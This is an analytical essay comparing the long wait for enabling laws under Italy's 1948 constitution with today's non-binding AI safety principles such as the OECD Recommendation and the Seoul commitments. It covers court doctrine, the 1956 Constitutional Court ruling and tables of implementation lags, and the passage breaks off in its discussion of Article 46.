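# From principle to enforceable law: Italy's 1948 constitution as a precedent for AI safety principles

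## Principles that need further law, in constitutions and in AI policy

Italy's republican constitution took effect on 1 January 1948. It provides for regions with elected councils and the power to make laws, and one of its closing provisions required the first regional elections within a year. Most of the country did not hold them on time. The ordinary regions, fifteen of today's twenty, started in 1970, according to *The Italian Constitution as a Revolutionary Agreement* (Cartabia, 2020), an essay by the then president of Italy's Constitutional Court. Until then, voters in ordinary regions such as Tuscany had no regional council to elect.

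The articles on regions remained in the constitution, but they needed further laws, for instance on which offices and staff the state would hand over. Parliament took two decades to pass them all.

Many texts on artificial intelligence (AI) are similar in structure to Italy's 1948 constitution. Governments, international bodies and companies have agreed on broad aims such as safety and accountability, and have left the binding detail for later. Italy offers almost eighty years of evidence on what happens to such principles. Whether any of it applies to AI depends on how similar the AI texts are to the constitution.

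### Provisions that work at once and provisions that wait

The US legal encyclopedia American Jurisprudence, in *Self-executing nature of constitutional provisions, generally*, defines a self-executing constitutional provision as one "operative without any necessity for further legislation", which means a court can apply it directly. It describes many other provisions as "only commands to the legislature". Enabling legislation is the later law that carries out such a command by creating rules, bodies, procedures or penalties.

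Italy's constitution contains both principles that a judge can apply directly and principles that need further law. Article 21, in the English text that the Chamber of Deputies published as *The Constitution of the Republic of Italy* (2023), includes the sentence "The press may not be subjected to any authorisation or censorship." If a police chief orders a newspaper to submit its pages before printing, a judge can see the conflict from that sentence alone. Article 46 gives workers a right to take part in managing the firms that employ them, but "in the ways and within the limits established by law". Suppose a worker had gone to court in 1950 to claim a say in running a factory. The judge would have had to decide which firms the right covers, whether it is a vote or only a hearing, and who represents the workforce, and so would in effect have written the missing law. In 2020 Cartabia still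 listed Article 46 among the provisions that nobody had carried out.

A single article often contains both kinds. Article 39 first makes the organisation of trade unions free, and a court can protect that freedom immediately. It then allows registered unions to sign collective agreements that bind everyone in the category of workers concerned. This requires a registration system, which still did not exist by 2020.

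The Constitutional Court, which can annul laws that conflict with the constitution, also needed further law before it could operate. Article 137 left the conditions for bringing a case to a later constitutional law, and the other rules for setting up the court to ordinary laws. The court gave its first decision in 1956. Until then, the principles had no specialised court to enforce them, and the ordinary courts disagreed about which provisions were binding. In February 1948 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary court, had already begun to sort them into binding commands and mere programmes for future legislation.

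### An assembly of rivals

American Jurisprudence notes that a constitution's drafters can make any provision self-executing. Why, then, did the Italians leave so much to later legislation?

The makeup of the Constituent Assembly is part of the answer. Italians elected it on 2 June 1946, the same day they voted to replace the monarchy with a republic. By the end of its mandate it had 552 members, including 209 Christian Democrats, 104 Communists and 65 Socialists. The rest belonged to smaller groups. No party had a majority, and none knew whether it would be in government or opposition after the next election. The Communists had already lost their place in the government in May 1947, but the assembly still adopted the constitution that December by 453 votes to 62.

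Cartabia connects that margin with the wording, mainly using the articles on the economy as her example. They make private enterprise free but allow the state to steer economic activity towards social purposes, and they recognise both public and private property. Supporters of free markets and of state control could both sign that. The jurist Piero Calamandrei gave a sharper account in 1955, saying that the right had compensated the left for its missed revolution by promising one in the constitution.

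Vague wording cannot fully explain delay, though. The constitution set a precise one-year deadline for regional elections, yet the ordinary regions did not hold them until 1970. Vague provisions often depend on further law, but so can precise ones, and clearer wording does not remove that dependence.

### What an AI principles document is

An AI principles document is a text in which a government, an international body or a group of companies states broad aims for AI without detailed duties or penalties. (The phrase "AI constitution" is also used, as in Lawfare, for a laboratory's own document on the values of its models.) Yilma (2025), in *From Principles to Process*, cites an inventory by AlgorithmWatch that listed 173 sets of AI ethics guidelines in January 2024.

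Ministers at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 member countries, adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) in May 2019. The OECD describes it as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The *Recommendation* contains five principles for everyone involved with AI, on matters such as transparency and accountability, and five recommendations for governments. In June 2019, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies welcomed a set of principles drawn from it. The OECD updated its definition of an AI system in 2023 and revised the text more widely in May 2024.

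The Recommendation is soft law, meaning norms meant to guide conduct that no court can enforce. The OECD states that its recommendations "are not legally binding", though they carry a political commitment and an expectation that governments will do their best. For AI, the members used a Recommendation rather than a Decision, the OECD's binding instrument, which obliges every member that does not abstain.

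*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) deals more directly with safety. It came out of the summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries, including Italy, and the European Union affirmed that developers of the most capable systems have "a particularly strong responsibility for ensuring the safety of these AI systems". The declaration mentions safety testing and evaluations as means, but does not specify which tests, or what result should stop a release.

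Principle 1.4 of the OECD text illustrates how much a rule would have to add to a principle. Under it, mechanisms should exist so that systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways "can be overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed".

| Question for a rule | What principle 1.4 contains | What a legislator would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | No specific duty-holder; a general clause calls on all "AI actors" according to their roles | The developer, the business that runs the system, or both; and who is responsible once anyone can download the model |
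| What must they do? | Have mechanisms in place "as appropriate" | Which behaviour counts as undesired, how fast a shutdown must work, what test proves that it works |
| By when? | No date | Before release, or within a fixed period for systems already in use |
| Who checks? | No inspector | Which authority, with what access to models and records |
| With what penalty? | None | A fine, a ban, or liability towards the people harmed |

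There is a decent case for leaving these details unspecified. The OECD wanted a standard flexible enough to last in a fast-moving field, and that flexibility allowed it to add the override wording in the 2024 revision. Yilma points out that principles for a narrow use, such as facial recognition, guide action better but may fall behind the technology, while general principles last longer but give only high-level guidance.

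Politics probably played a part too, as it did in Rome. The Bletchley signatories included both the United States and China, and the text is full of qualifiers such as "as appropriate" and "based on national circumstances". These look like wording chosen so that rivals could all sign, although the text alone cannot prove it.

### Four features to compare

A constitution differs most from an AI principles document in legal rank. Everyone in Italy, including every body of the state, must observe the constitution as "the fundamental law of the Republic", and a statute that the Constitutional Court finds unconstitutional loses its effect the day after the decision is published. Even an article still waiting for its enabling law therefore ranks above ordinary statutes, while the OECD principles do not rank above any law. Soft law will not necessarily wait longer for its statutes, however. The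 constitution's high rank did not speed up the creation of the regions, and low rank makes a text easy to update. The OECD revised its principles twice in five years, whereas each house of the Italian parliament must vote twice, at least three months apart, to amend the constitution.

The second feature is the addressee. Italy's unfinished articles mostly address the legislature, with phrases like "the law shall establish". AI documents vary in whom they address. In AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, the entry *OECD AI Principles (May 2024 update)* (2024) classes the Recommendation as a text mainly for governments, although the Recommendation's first section also calls on developers and users of AI. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) classes the commitments as a text for the private sector. The UK government and South Korea announced these voluntary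 promises by 16 companies, including Google, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, in May 2024. Each company promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The addressee matters because a company can carry out such a promise immediately, without a statute. It can also change its approach if it publicly explains the change.

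The texts also differ in who judges a breach. Article 134 of the Italian constitution gives disputes over the constitutionality of laws to the Constitutional Court, whose members do not answer to parliament. The OECD's arrangement is much softer. Its Digital Policy Committee reports to the organisation's council on how the Recommendation is working, eventually at intervals of up to ten years. The 2024 report found that governments were implementing the text and that it remained fully relevant. That finding deserves some caution, because the committee that wrote the report had also proposed the Recommendation. Under the Seoul commitments, each company assesses whether it has crossed its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate".

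The last feature is the law that applies in the meantime. In Italy after 1948, the old law applied until parliament passed each enabling law. The constitution's transitory provisions kept the existing rules on the judiciary until parliament passed new ones, and left provinces and municipalities with the functions they already had. Much of the old law was fascist, including the Criminal Code of 1930, the Civil Code of 1942 and the public-order law of 1931, which all stayed in force. Cartabia describes how the Constitutional Court and the ordinary judges then spent decades bringing the old legislation into line with the constitution, one norm at a time.

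Until specific AI laws are passed, general law applies. The preamble to the OECD text recognises that existing rules on human rights, consumer protection, personal data, intellectual property and competition already bear on AI. Italy's position was probably worse in one respect, since its old statutes sometimes required the opposite of what the new principles demanded. General law is more likely to omit what an AI principle requires, as with consumer statutes that were not written to cover overriding a misbehaving model.

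### Measuring the wait

Lag is the time from a principle's adoption to the passage of its enabling law. The time until the law starts to apply and the time until it is first enforced should be counted separately, because the three dates can be years apart. A parliament can pass a statute but postpone its duties, and a duty can be in force long before any authority acts on it. The twenty-two years for the Italian regions should be compared with a figure for an AI law only if both are measured to the same kind of event.

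The choice of start date can also distort the measured lag between a principle and its enabling law. It hardly matters for Italy, where the constitution took effect ten days after the vote of December 1947. It matters a good deal for a text that is revised repeatedly, such as the OECD's, whose general principle of safety dates from 2019 but whose wording on override dates only from 2024. An average that leaves out provisions still waiting for an enabling law will also make a country look faster than it is.

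### Earlier comparisons

Other writers have looked for precedents for AI principles. Yilma compares them with Internet bills of rights, the charters of online rights that campaigners, companies and some governments drew up, many of them after Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance in 2013. Interest in those charters then faded, and Yilma expects the same to happen to AI principles unless some lasting institutional process clarifies them and gives them legitimacy. Yilma also mentions earlier work that drew lessons from public health ethics and from sustainability. IT for Change's essay *Imagining the AI We Want* (2020) is closer in vocabulary to the Italian comparison because it treats non-binding AI ethics as a form of "AI constitutionalism". IT for Change objects that small groups of experts in rich countries wrote most of the guidelines, while the people affected had little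 or no say. An elected assembly wrote Italy's constitution, so the comparison with AI guidelines is weak in that respect.

No one appears to have compared AI principles with the Italian constitution and its long wait for enabling laws. The comparison is untested and could fail in at least two ways. Italian principles may have eventually got their laws because they had constitutional rank and, from 1956, a court to enforce them. If so, there is no reason to expect soft law without a court behind it to follow the same path. Companies may also act on AI principles without any statute, in which case the delay would matter less than it did to the voter in Tuscany, who could not set up a region on her own.

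## Court doctrine: what a principle can do before a law carries it out

On 7 February 1948, less than six weeks after the constitution took effect, the Court of Cassation had to decide whether Article 25 already applied. The article forbids punishing anyone except under a law that was in force before the act, but a 1944 decree had made serious crimes of the fascist period, including collaboration, punishable after the fact. The court's joint criminal sections, the enlarged panel that settles disputed points of criminal law, divided constitutional provisions into two kinds. A preceptive norm commands or forbids something with immediate effect. A programmatic norm sets a goal for the legislature to carry out and, in the court's view, left older statutes untouched in the meantime. The judges classed the ban on retroactive punishment as programmatic, so the decree stayed in force.

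The label is odd for that sentence, since a judge needs no further statute to compare the date of a law with the date of a crime. The consequence of applying Article 25 at once may explain the label. Grasso (2017), in *La sentenza n. 1 del 1956. Sessant'anni dopo*, follows the jurist Andrea Guazzarotti in pointing out that this would have turned an anti-fascist constitution against a decree that punished fascist crimes, though it is unclear whether the judges had this in mind.

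Courts soon used the distinction for a different purpose, to deny programmatic provisions any immediate effect on earlier legislation, much of it fascist. D'Atena (2009), in *Normas programáticas y pluralismo axiológico en el derecho constitucional*, cites as examples rulings by the Council of State in May 1948 and the Brescia court of appeal in July.

### How the Court of Cassation sorted the articles

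The Court of Cassation treated some constitutional provisions as immediately applicable. Article 111 allows appeals to the court against judgments that break the law, but a 1946 decree had restricted the grounds for such appeals. In *Sentenza 5 maggio 1949, n. 1131* (1949), the court's joint civil sections described three classes of constitutional provision: programmatic ones, preceptive ones whose application has to wait, and those that apply immediately. They put Article 111 in the last class and treated the 1946 restriction as repealed. The judges conceded that the article's wording was ambiguous, yet they found a peremptory command in it. The ruling widened their own power to review other courts, but it can also be explained without self-interest, since the court already existed and the judges could not see what other measure or body the provision still needed.

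Freedom of expression also seemed not to need a law to carry it out. Article 113 of the 1931 public-order law required police permission to hand out leaflets in the street, put up posters or address the public by loudspeaker. Article 21 of the constitution gives everyone the right to express their thoughts freely by any means. In 1950 a criminal section of the Court of Cassation held that Article 21 had tacitly repealed Article 113. Shortly afterwards, on 15 April, the joint criminal sections held the opposite in a case against a defendant named Binazzi. They called Article 21 merely programmatic and said it needed implementing legislation, which the press law of February 1948 had not completed.

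The Court of Cassation defended this position most fully in *Sezione III, 12 ottobre 1950* (1950), the case of a man named Morroni who had painted slogans on a road with lime. The judges argued that Article 21, taken literally, would allow unchecked insult and incitement to crime, and that prosecuting people afterwards would not help because nobody could trace the people responsible. They said a constitutional maxim needs a specific command, or at least defined limits, before it can bind. Article 21 had neither, so they treated it as a solemn warning to the legislature and the other powers of the state.

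This argument has some merit, because a right to free expression does need boundaries, and a legislature is better placed to draw them than a judge deciding a particular case. But Article 113 drew no boundaries either. It left the decision to the police, and the judges presumed that officers would not refuse arbitrarily in the new democratic climate.

Not all lower courts followed the Binazzi ruling. The Court of Cassation's *Sezioni Unite Penali, sentenza 31 marzo 1951* (1951) concerned fascist slogans chalked on walls in Reggio Emilia. The trial court had acquitted the defendants of the police-law offence because it believed it was settled that Article 21 had repealed Article 113. The joint sections said the trial court was unaware of Binazzi and sent that part of the case to a different court. For some years, whether a person could lawfully put up a poster depended a good deal on which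 judge heard the case.

### Crisafulli: every provision binds

The constitutional lawyer Vezio Crisafulli attacked this practice in a 1952 book on the constitution's provisions of principle. He argued that every constitutional provision is a binding legal norm, including those that only set goals. According to Sontag and Cocchi, in *Platônicas manifestações de boas intenções*, opponents of this view were mostly lawyers of an older liberal training, who expected a legal rule to supply a ready-made solution for a particular dispute and found a constitution full of goals eccentric.

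Part of Crisafulli's case was about consistency. Courts would treat a provision as fully binding on one occasion and file the same provision under good intentions on another, which made the law uncertain and brought the new institutions into disrepute. The rest of it went back to the bargain in the Constituent Assembly. Because the rival parties had agreed on the programmatic articles only after hard negotiation, Crisafulli took these articles to express minimum demands so basic that nobody could later neglect them. This turns a familiar objection around. If rivals wrote down a goal because they could not agree on the details, that shows how much the goal mattered to them. (It could also show that some of them signed only because the goal committed them to nothing. Crisafulli's argument does not really exclude that reading.)

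"Binding" did not mean that a citizen could walk into court and claim a house or a job. Sontag and Cocchi describe Crisafulli as very cautious about rights that courts would enforce directly, and optimistic that political institutions would deliver the rest. D'Atena separates three effects that a programmatic norm has, on this view, before any enabling law exists:

- The legislature has a legal duty to pursue the goal, and not only a political one.
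- Any lower-ranking law that is incompatible with the norm is unconstitutional.
- Judges can draw on the norm when they interpret other laws or fill gaps in them.

The second effect was the stronger one, but the court meant to apply it was not yet operating in 1952. In the meantime, one of the constitution's transitional provisions let ordinary judges review statutes. Dolso explains in *Origine ed evoluzione della giustizia costituzionale in Italia* that their findings took effect only in the case at hand. Grasso adds that the judges of the time were not used to thinking of a constitution as a superior norm, and used the power timidly. Most of the senior judges had also served under fascism. Meniconi (2017), in *La magistratura nella storia costituzionale repubblicana*, reports a count showing that the post-war purge permanently removed only 5 of the 37 heads and chief prosecutors of the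 Court of Cassation and the courts of appeal.

### Judgment 1/1956

The Constitutional Court's first case was about Article 113. On 27 December 1955 Antonino Caponnetto, a magistrate in Prato, suspended the trials of two workers, Catani and Masi, who had handed out trade-union leaflets without police permission. He asked the new court whether the permission rule was constitutional. Judges from Catania to Vicenza sent the same question, and the court joined thirty such referrals into one case.

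The Constitutional Court's *Sentenza 1/1956* lists eighteen referrals from local magistrates, eight from tribunals, three from courts of appeal, one from an assize court and none from the Court of Cassation. Most of the defendants had distributed leaflets, put up posters or newspapers, or used loudspeakers without permission. One was a deputy mayor on trial for not removing other people's unauthorised posters after the local carabinieri commander had pressed for it.

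The state's lawyers tried to stop the case before the court reached the question of free speech. They argued that the Constitutional Court had nothing to decide about a law older than the constitution, whether the constitutional provision at issue was preceptive or programmatic. In their view, a preceptive provision repeals any incompatible older law, as a new statute would, and only the ordinary courts decide questions of repeal. A programmatic provision, they said, gives instructions for the future and cannot make an existing law defective.

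This argument was stronger than its defeat suggests. Under the provisions that open the Civil Code, a later law already repealed any earlier law incompatible with it. The prevailing case law of the Court of Cassation, the highest ordinary court, supported the state on Article 21. It also seems strange to say that the drafters of a 1931 law violated a constitution that did not yet exist. If the argument had succeeded, the Court of Cassation would have kept jurisdiction over all fascist legislation, and the new court could have reviewed only laws that parliament had passed since 1948.

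The Constitutional Court first noted that Article 134, which sets out its powers, does not distinguish between old and new laws. It then reasoned that a rigid constitution, meaning one that an ordinary statute cannot change, outranks a statute regardless of which came first.

That allowed the judges to separate repeal from unconstitutionality, which the state had treated as the same thing. A later rule repeals an earlier one because a judge cannot apply both, so the later rule normally has to be complete enough to apply. Each ordinary judge decides this for the case in hand, so one court could treat Article 113 as repealed while another still convicted people under it. A law is unconstitutional if it conflicts with a higher law. Only the Constitutional Court can declare this, and its declaration applies to everybody. The judges observed that the conditions for repeal are much narrower, so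 a law that has not been repealed can still be unconstitutional.

The long dispute over whether Article 21 was preceptive or programmatic therefore lost most of its importance. The court said the distinction might decide whether Article 113 had been repealed, but that a law can also be unconstitutional because it conflicts with a programmatic norm. The defence had already made this argument, and one of the thirty referrals repeated it.

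The judges went on to take the label itself apart. Under "programmatic", they found, lawyers had been lumping together provisions of three kinds:

- Some only sketch generic programmes, whose realisation is uncertain because it depends on circumstances that may or may not arise.
- Others contain a programme so concrete that it binds the legislature immediately, and affects both how judges read older laws and whether parts of those laws remain in force.
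- Others again lay down fundamental principles that bear on the whole of legislation.

The court gave no examples and did not say which group Article 21 belonged to. It turned instead to what the two articles provide. A report published in Germany at the time, *Die ersten Urteile des italienischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs* (1956), places Article 21 in the second group.

The court partly agreed with the state. It held that regulating how people use a right does not violate the right, since "the concept of limit is inherent in the concept of right". Free expression does not cover disturbing the public peace, and the police keep their task of preventing crime. A permission rule tied to that purpose would have been constitutional, but Article 113 gave the police unlimited discretion, so granting or refusing permission could amount to allowing or suppressing an opinion case by case. Since 1947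 people had been able to appeal a refusal to the public prosecutor, but this did not fix the problem, because the prosecutor had no criteria to apply either.

On 5 June 1956 the court annulled six of the article's seven paragraphs. It spared the one that confined posters to designated places.

### From one ruling to a habit of judging

The decision put the government in an awkward position. According to *Die ersten Urteile des italienischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs*, the executive had maintained that most fundamental rights would bind only after parliament had passed laws to carry them out, and had kept applying fascist statutes on that basis. The judges had also asked for a replacement for Article 113 that would regulate free expression without injuring it, and noted that several bills were before parliament. In September 1956 the court's president, Enrico De Nicola, offered to resign because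 government and parliament were too slow in replacing the annulled laws, but he withdrew the offer after receiving assurances. Grasso records that parliament never took up the request in the first judgment.

The Constitutional Court also annulled provisions one at a time. In July 1956, weeks after the June ruling, the magistrate at Gravina fined two young men 4,000 lire each under Article 68 of the same police law. They objected that this article also conflicted with Article 21 of the constitution. As the Court later recorded, the magistrate answered that an ordinary judge could not extend the ruling to Article 68 by analogy. The challenge to Article 68 therefore needed its own referral to the Court.

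The method thus relied on ordinary judges to notice conflicts and refer them to the Constitutional Court. In September 1965 the national association of magistrates adopted a motion at its Gardone congress that judges should apply the constitution directly where technically possible, refer statutes they could not reconcile with it to the Constitutional Court, and interpret all other laws in line with its principles. This was close to what Crisafulli had argued thirteen years earlier. The motion was not binding, but it committed the judges' own association to a view that the Court of Cassation had resisted in 1950.

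A court's power to annul laws helps only if its judges are willing to use it, and the Constitutional Court sometimes hesitated. In 1961 it upheld the crime of adultery, which the fascist-era code did not apply to husbands in the same way as to wives. Grasso counts this among the decisions in which the court was too cautious.

### What annulment cannot do

Catani and Masi needed only the removal of a rule. Once the permission requirement was gone, people could hand out leaflets without anyone having to set up an office or fund anything. Many constitutional promises need more than that. D'Atena's example is Article 37, which promises special protection to working mothers and their children. If a statute allowed employers to dismiss women for becoming mothers, the Constitutional Court could strike it down with no further legislation. The court did something close to this in 1991, when it held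 that a dismissal during pregnancy or the child's first year had to be void. The law then in force only suspended the dismissal's effect during that period. A ruling of this kind can't create paid maternity leave, because somebody has to decide how long the leave lasts, how much is paid and who pays. D'Atena concludes that only the legislature can do that.

The same goes for institutions. Pinelli (2018) recounts in *Processi di attuazione costituzionale e periodizzazioni della Repubblica* that Crisafulli distinguished the laws parliament must pass to create bodies the constitution requires from those it may pass at its discretion to pursue the constitution's broader goals. Parliament has a stricter duty to pass the first kind, but a court still cannot pass them in its place. Parliament created both the ordinary regions and the national health service by statute. A court could not have elected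 a regional council in Tuscany or hired nurses by annulling a law, and until parliament legislated on the subject there was no law to annul. Courts in Germany and the European Union have developed ways of dealing with overdue laws, though these too mostly press a legislature to act.

The limit is not absolute. Pinelli describes how the Constitutional Court later used its rulings to add benefits to existing statutes, for instance by covering people whom parliament had left out. The court could do this only where there was already a scheme to extend, and many constitutional lawyers still found it hard to justify because the court was in effect spending public money.

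Ordinary judges went further with wages. Article 36 entitles workers to pay that is sufficient and proportionate to their work, but it doesn't name an amount. The drafters expected collective agreements under Article 39 to set the amounts, but those agreements require unions to register, and the registration system was never created. Unregistered unions could still sign private agreements, but these covered only the unions' own members. Article 36 might have had no practical effect for workers outside those unions.

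The courts instead applied the right to proportionate pay directly. In a dispute over a nurse's or a printer's pay, D'Atena explains, a judge would treat the wage in the relevant private agreement as a reliable estimate of proportionate pay and award it to a non-member. The judges had no minimum-wage statute, so they combined a binding right with a standard that other people had already negotiated. This is probably why the solution worked for pay and could not work for regions.

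### AI principles against the two conditions

The 1956 reasoning depended on two conditions that AI principles documents do not meet. The constitution outranked the police law, and a court had the power to annul laws that conflicted with the constitution.

If a parliament allowed hospitals to run triage software that staff cannot override, the law would conflict with principle 1.4 of the OECD's Recommendation, on overriding harmful systems. But the Recommendation does not rank above a statute, so a judge would still have to apply the law and would have nowhere to refer the conflict. A magistrate in Prato could start the process that ended Article 113, whereas the OECD's procedure leads to a committee report. Under the Seoul commitments, companies assess their own compliance.

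An Italian patient could challenge the imaginary triage law, but would have to rely on the constitutional right to health in Article 32. The OECD text might then help a judge understand what safe software involves. This resembles the last of D'Atena's three effects, using a norm to interpret other law, except that OECD principles are not binding.

Giving AI principles constitutional rank and a court of their own would change less than one might expect, because the usual difficulty with AI is that no statute exists. No current law forbids developers from building in an override, so a court would find little to strike down, and it could not set up an inspectorate or choose a shutdown test. In that respect principle 1.4 is closer to paid maternity leave, which also needed legislation, than to the Prato leaflets case of 1956, where the court was dealing with a statute that conflicted with the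 constitution.

The wage cases look like the more useful precedent. If someone harmed by an AI system sued its developer for negligence, a judge could ask whether the company had kept to its published safety thresholds, and treat them as evidence of what reasonable care required. The binding force would come from existing liability law, much as it comes from older statutes when regulators apply them to AI. But the injured person would be in a weaker position than the Italian workers, because unions and employers bargained over the wages that judges borrowed, while an AI company largely writes its own thresholds and can set them low.

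## The Italian record, provision by provision

A court ruling could save the leaflet distributors of Prato from conviction, but regional councils and a national health service required legislation from parliament. The wait for that legislation varied greatly from one article of the constitution to the next.

Some of the constitution took effect almost at once. In 1948, as Cartabia notes, Italy got a new parliament, a new president and a new government. All three had forerunners. Italy had had a parliament and a cabinet since the nineteenth century, and a transitional provision simply gave the provisional head of state the title of president on 1 January. The bodies that the constitution invented took far longer. (The judges' governing council did have a namesake from 1907, but that one mostly advised the justice minister, while the new one was to take over the minister's power over judges'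 careers.)

The table lists ten provisions that got a law and one that still has none. Each lag is the time from 1 January 1948 to the passage of the law, rounded to the nearest year. Parliament passed the school and health laws in late December, so those two lags are a year longer than subtracting calendar years would give.

| Article | Promise | Enabling law | In operation | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
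| 134–137 | A Constitutional Court | Law 87/1953 | 1956 | 5 |
| 99 | A national economic and labour council (CNEL) to advise parliament and government | Law 33/1957 | 1958 | 9 |
| 104–105 | A council to govern judges' careers | Law 195/1958 | 1959 | 10 |
| 34 | At least eight years of free, compulsory schooling | Law 1859/1962, on middle schools | 1963 | 15 |
| 114 onwards | Ordinary regions | Several, the last being Law 281/1970 | 1970 | 22 |
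| 75 and 138 | Referendums on statutes and constitutional amendments | Law 352/1970 | 1970; first vote in 1974 | 22 |
| 35 onwards | Protection of workers | Law 300/1970, the Workers' Statute | 1970 | 22 |
| 32 | Health care as a right | Law 833/1978 | 1980 | 31 |
| 40 | A right to strike, within limits set by law | Law 146/1990, for essential services only | 1990 | 42 |
| 46 | A say for workers in running firms | Law 76/2025 | 2025 | 77 |
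| 39, second part | Collective agreements binding on a whole category of workers | None | – | Almost 79 so far |

### What the median leaves out

The median lag of the ten completed provisions is 22 years, and it is the same when measured to the year each provision came into operation. The mean is higher, at 25.5 years, because of the long lag for Article 46. The median stays at 22 because Parliament passed the Workers' Statute, the referendum law and the last of the regional laws within ten days of each other in May 1970.

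Article 39 can be included in a median but not a mean, because its wait is already longer than all the others but nobody knows when it will end. Including it leaves the median at 22, which would stay the same with up to three unfinished provisions. The median would rise to 26.5 with four and to 31 with five. With ten, half the provisions on the list would be unfinished, so there would be no median.

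The choice of provisions matters at least as much. All of these cases are well known, most of them partly because they were late. Adding parliament, the president and the government to the ten completed provisions, each with a lag of zero, would lower the median to 15 years. The 22-year median is therefore a fair summary for new institutions and social promises, but not for the constitution as a whole.

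The delays also differed in what people went without. Before 1970, voters in Tuscany had no regional council. Workers, by contrast, went on strike throughout the 42 years before Law 146/1990, which limited a right they already had. The law requires notice and a minimum level of service in fields such as health, transport, education and justice (Articolotre, *Diritto di sciopero*, 2026). It does not cover strikes in other fields, so Zoppoli (2026), in *Partecipazione dei lavoratori e democrazia economica nel quadro dei principi costituzionali*, considers it only a partial implementation of Article 40.

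### The deadlines in the constitution's own text

In the English text on the Italian presidency's website, the constitution's transitional provisions set deadlines for several of these tasks and some smaller ones, but attached no consequence to missing them.

| Provision | Task | Due by | What happened | Late by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XVII | Constituent Assembly to decide the Senate election law, the special regional statutes and the press law | 31 January 1948 | The assembly finished by that day | On time |
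| VIII | Call elections to provincial bodies | End of 1948 | First votes in May 1951 | 2 years 5 months |
| VIII | Call elections to regional councils | End of 1948 | Ordinary regions voted in June 1970 | 21 years 5 months |
| VI | Reorganise the Supreme Military Tribunal | End of 1948 | Parliament abolished it in 1981 | About 32 years |
| XVI | Review earlier constitutional laws | End of 1948 | No general review | Never done |
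| IX | Adapt state laws to the regions' powers | End of 1950 | Main transfers of functions in 1972 and 1977 | 21 years or more |
| VI | Review the special courts | End of 1952 | Piecemeal; reform of the tax commissions in 1972 | About 20 years for tax |

The only task finished on time was passing the special regional statutes, which the Constituent Assembly did itself before it dissolved. Four of the five regions with special autonomy had elected councils by 1949. The tasks the Assembly left to later parliaments all ran late.

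Provision VIII allows an unusually clean comparison because a single sentence set the same deadline for provincial and regional elections. The provinces, which already had offices, staff and functions, voted more than two years late. The ordinary regions, which had to be built from nothing, voted nineteen years after the provinces. The quick start of parliament and government fits this pattern, although two kinds of body can also differ in other ways, such as how much a governing party stands to lose from them.

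As the deadline for regional elections approached, parliament passed an ordinary law that moved it into 1949, and then another that moved it to 1950. The second date also passed without elections, and nobody faced a penalty. The delay also kept regional delegates from voting for president. The constitution gives them that vote, but Provision II allowed the two houses to elect a president alone if any regional council did not yet exist. The houses did so four times, and regional delegates first took part in 1971.

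Something similar happened to the special courts, which decided matters such as tax disputes outside the ordinary judiciary. The Constitutional Court held that the five-year limit was not a strict deadline, so these courts did not lose their powers when it expired. In the 1960s it closed several of them itself by annulling the rules they were based on. Conscripts tried in military courts could not appeal on the facts of their case until the reform of 1981.

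Two other provisions set five-year limits without requiring action by a deadline. Provision XII limited how long a law could restrict the political rights of fascist leaders. Provision XI gave parliament five years to create extra regions under easier conditions. Parliament let that period lapse, reopened it by constitutional law in 1958, and created Molise just before the new period ended in 1963.

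### Article 39: still no law

Trade union freedom under Article 39 has worked from the start, but the article's second part, on binding collective agreements, still has no enabling law as of December 2026. That spring, Diritti & Lavoro Flash's *Vizi e virtù del salario giusto* (2026) observed that the government had no intention of passing one, and that no earlier government had either.

The missing law would have to define where one category of workers ends and the next begins, which Italian lawyers call the question of perimeters. The two parts of the article are in tension here. If the state draws the categories, it limits unions' freedom to organise. *Come uscire da ottant’anni di «diritto sindacale transitorio»* (2026), a set of conference slides from pietroichino.it, gives the example of airline pilots, who could not have won their own national agreement in 1976 if categories had been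 fixed in advance. But unions and employers can draw categories to suit themselves if the choice is left to them. In 2020 an association of food-delivery platforms signed an agreement for riders with a single union, UGL. In the view of Diritti & Lavoro Flash, this created a sector in which that union could call itself representative.

Recent governments have tried to achieve some of the effect without passing the law. Law 144/2025 authorised the government to extend the terms of whichever agreement employers applied most widely to all workers. The large unions objected because this would let employers' choices decide which union counted, and the government changed course. Its Decree-Law 62 of 30 April 2026 required every employer to match the overall pay in agreements signed by the most representative organisations. That could raise pay significantly for low-paid workers, because rival agreements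 in some sectors pay over 30% less. But the decree covered only pay, and it contained no method for comparing how representative unions were.

Judges have continued to fill gaps in the law. In October 2023 the Court of Cassation ruled that a labour judge may set pay above the level in a collective agreement if that level is too low to satisfy Article 36. An objection on pietroichino.it is that hundreds of judges could set hundreds of different minimum wages, and that choosing a minimum is a political decision anyway. Another Cassation ruling set criteria for how representative a union must be to have workplace representatives (NT+ Diritto, *Rsa anche senza firma del Ccnl, come si misura la rappresentatività*, October 2026). It compares unions nationally within a sector, using the average of their shares of members and votes, so someone must still define the sector. Union and employer confederations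 reached a framework agreement in autumn 2026, but Ichino (2026), in *Rappresentanza sindacale*, found that it left the sector boundaries unresolved.

Caruso (2025) describes the legislative gap as so stable that it has become almost a normal part of the system, with courts setting the criteria that the constitution meant legislation to set. After almost eight decades, this seems right. Even without a law, workers and firms have had rules from judges, private agreements and emergency decrees, but these rules have changed from one ruling to the next, and no parliament has ever settled them.

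### Article 46: a law with few duties

Workers' councils in Italian factories predate the constitution. In February 1944 Mussolini's rump state in the north created management councils by decree. In April 1945 the resistance committee for northern Italy repealed the decree but kept the councils as democratic bodies. The Allied authorities did not recognise this decision. Firms and workers still set up councils by contract, and by December there were more than 500 in the north, according to Gentile (2025), in *La legge n. 76/2025 sulla partecipazione dei lavoratori nelle imprese*. Two bills to give the councils a legal basis failed in the autumn of 1946. Employers opposed them, the parties had lost enthusiasm, and the unions did not push for them.

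When the argument reached the Constituent Assembly, its members agreed that workers should have some say in their firms, but Christian Democrats and Liberals worried about the unity of management. The right to participate in an earlier draft became a right to collaborate in the final Article 46. Zoppoli recounts that the Communist union leader Giuseppe Di Vittorio accepted the new word as a synonym.

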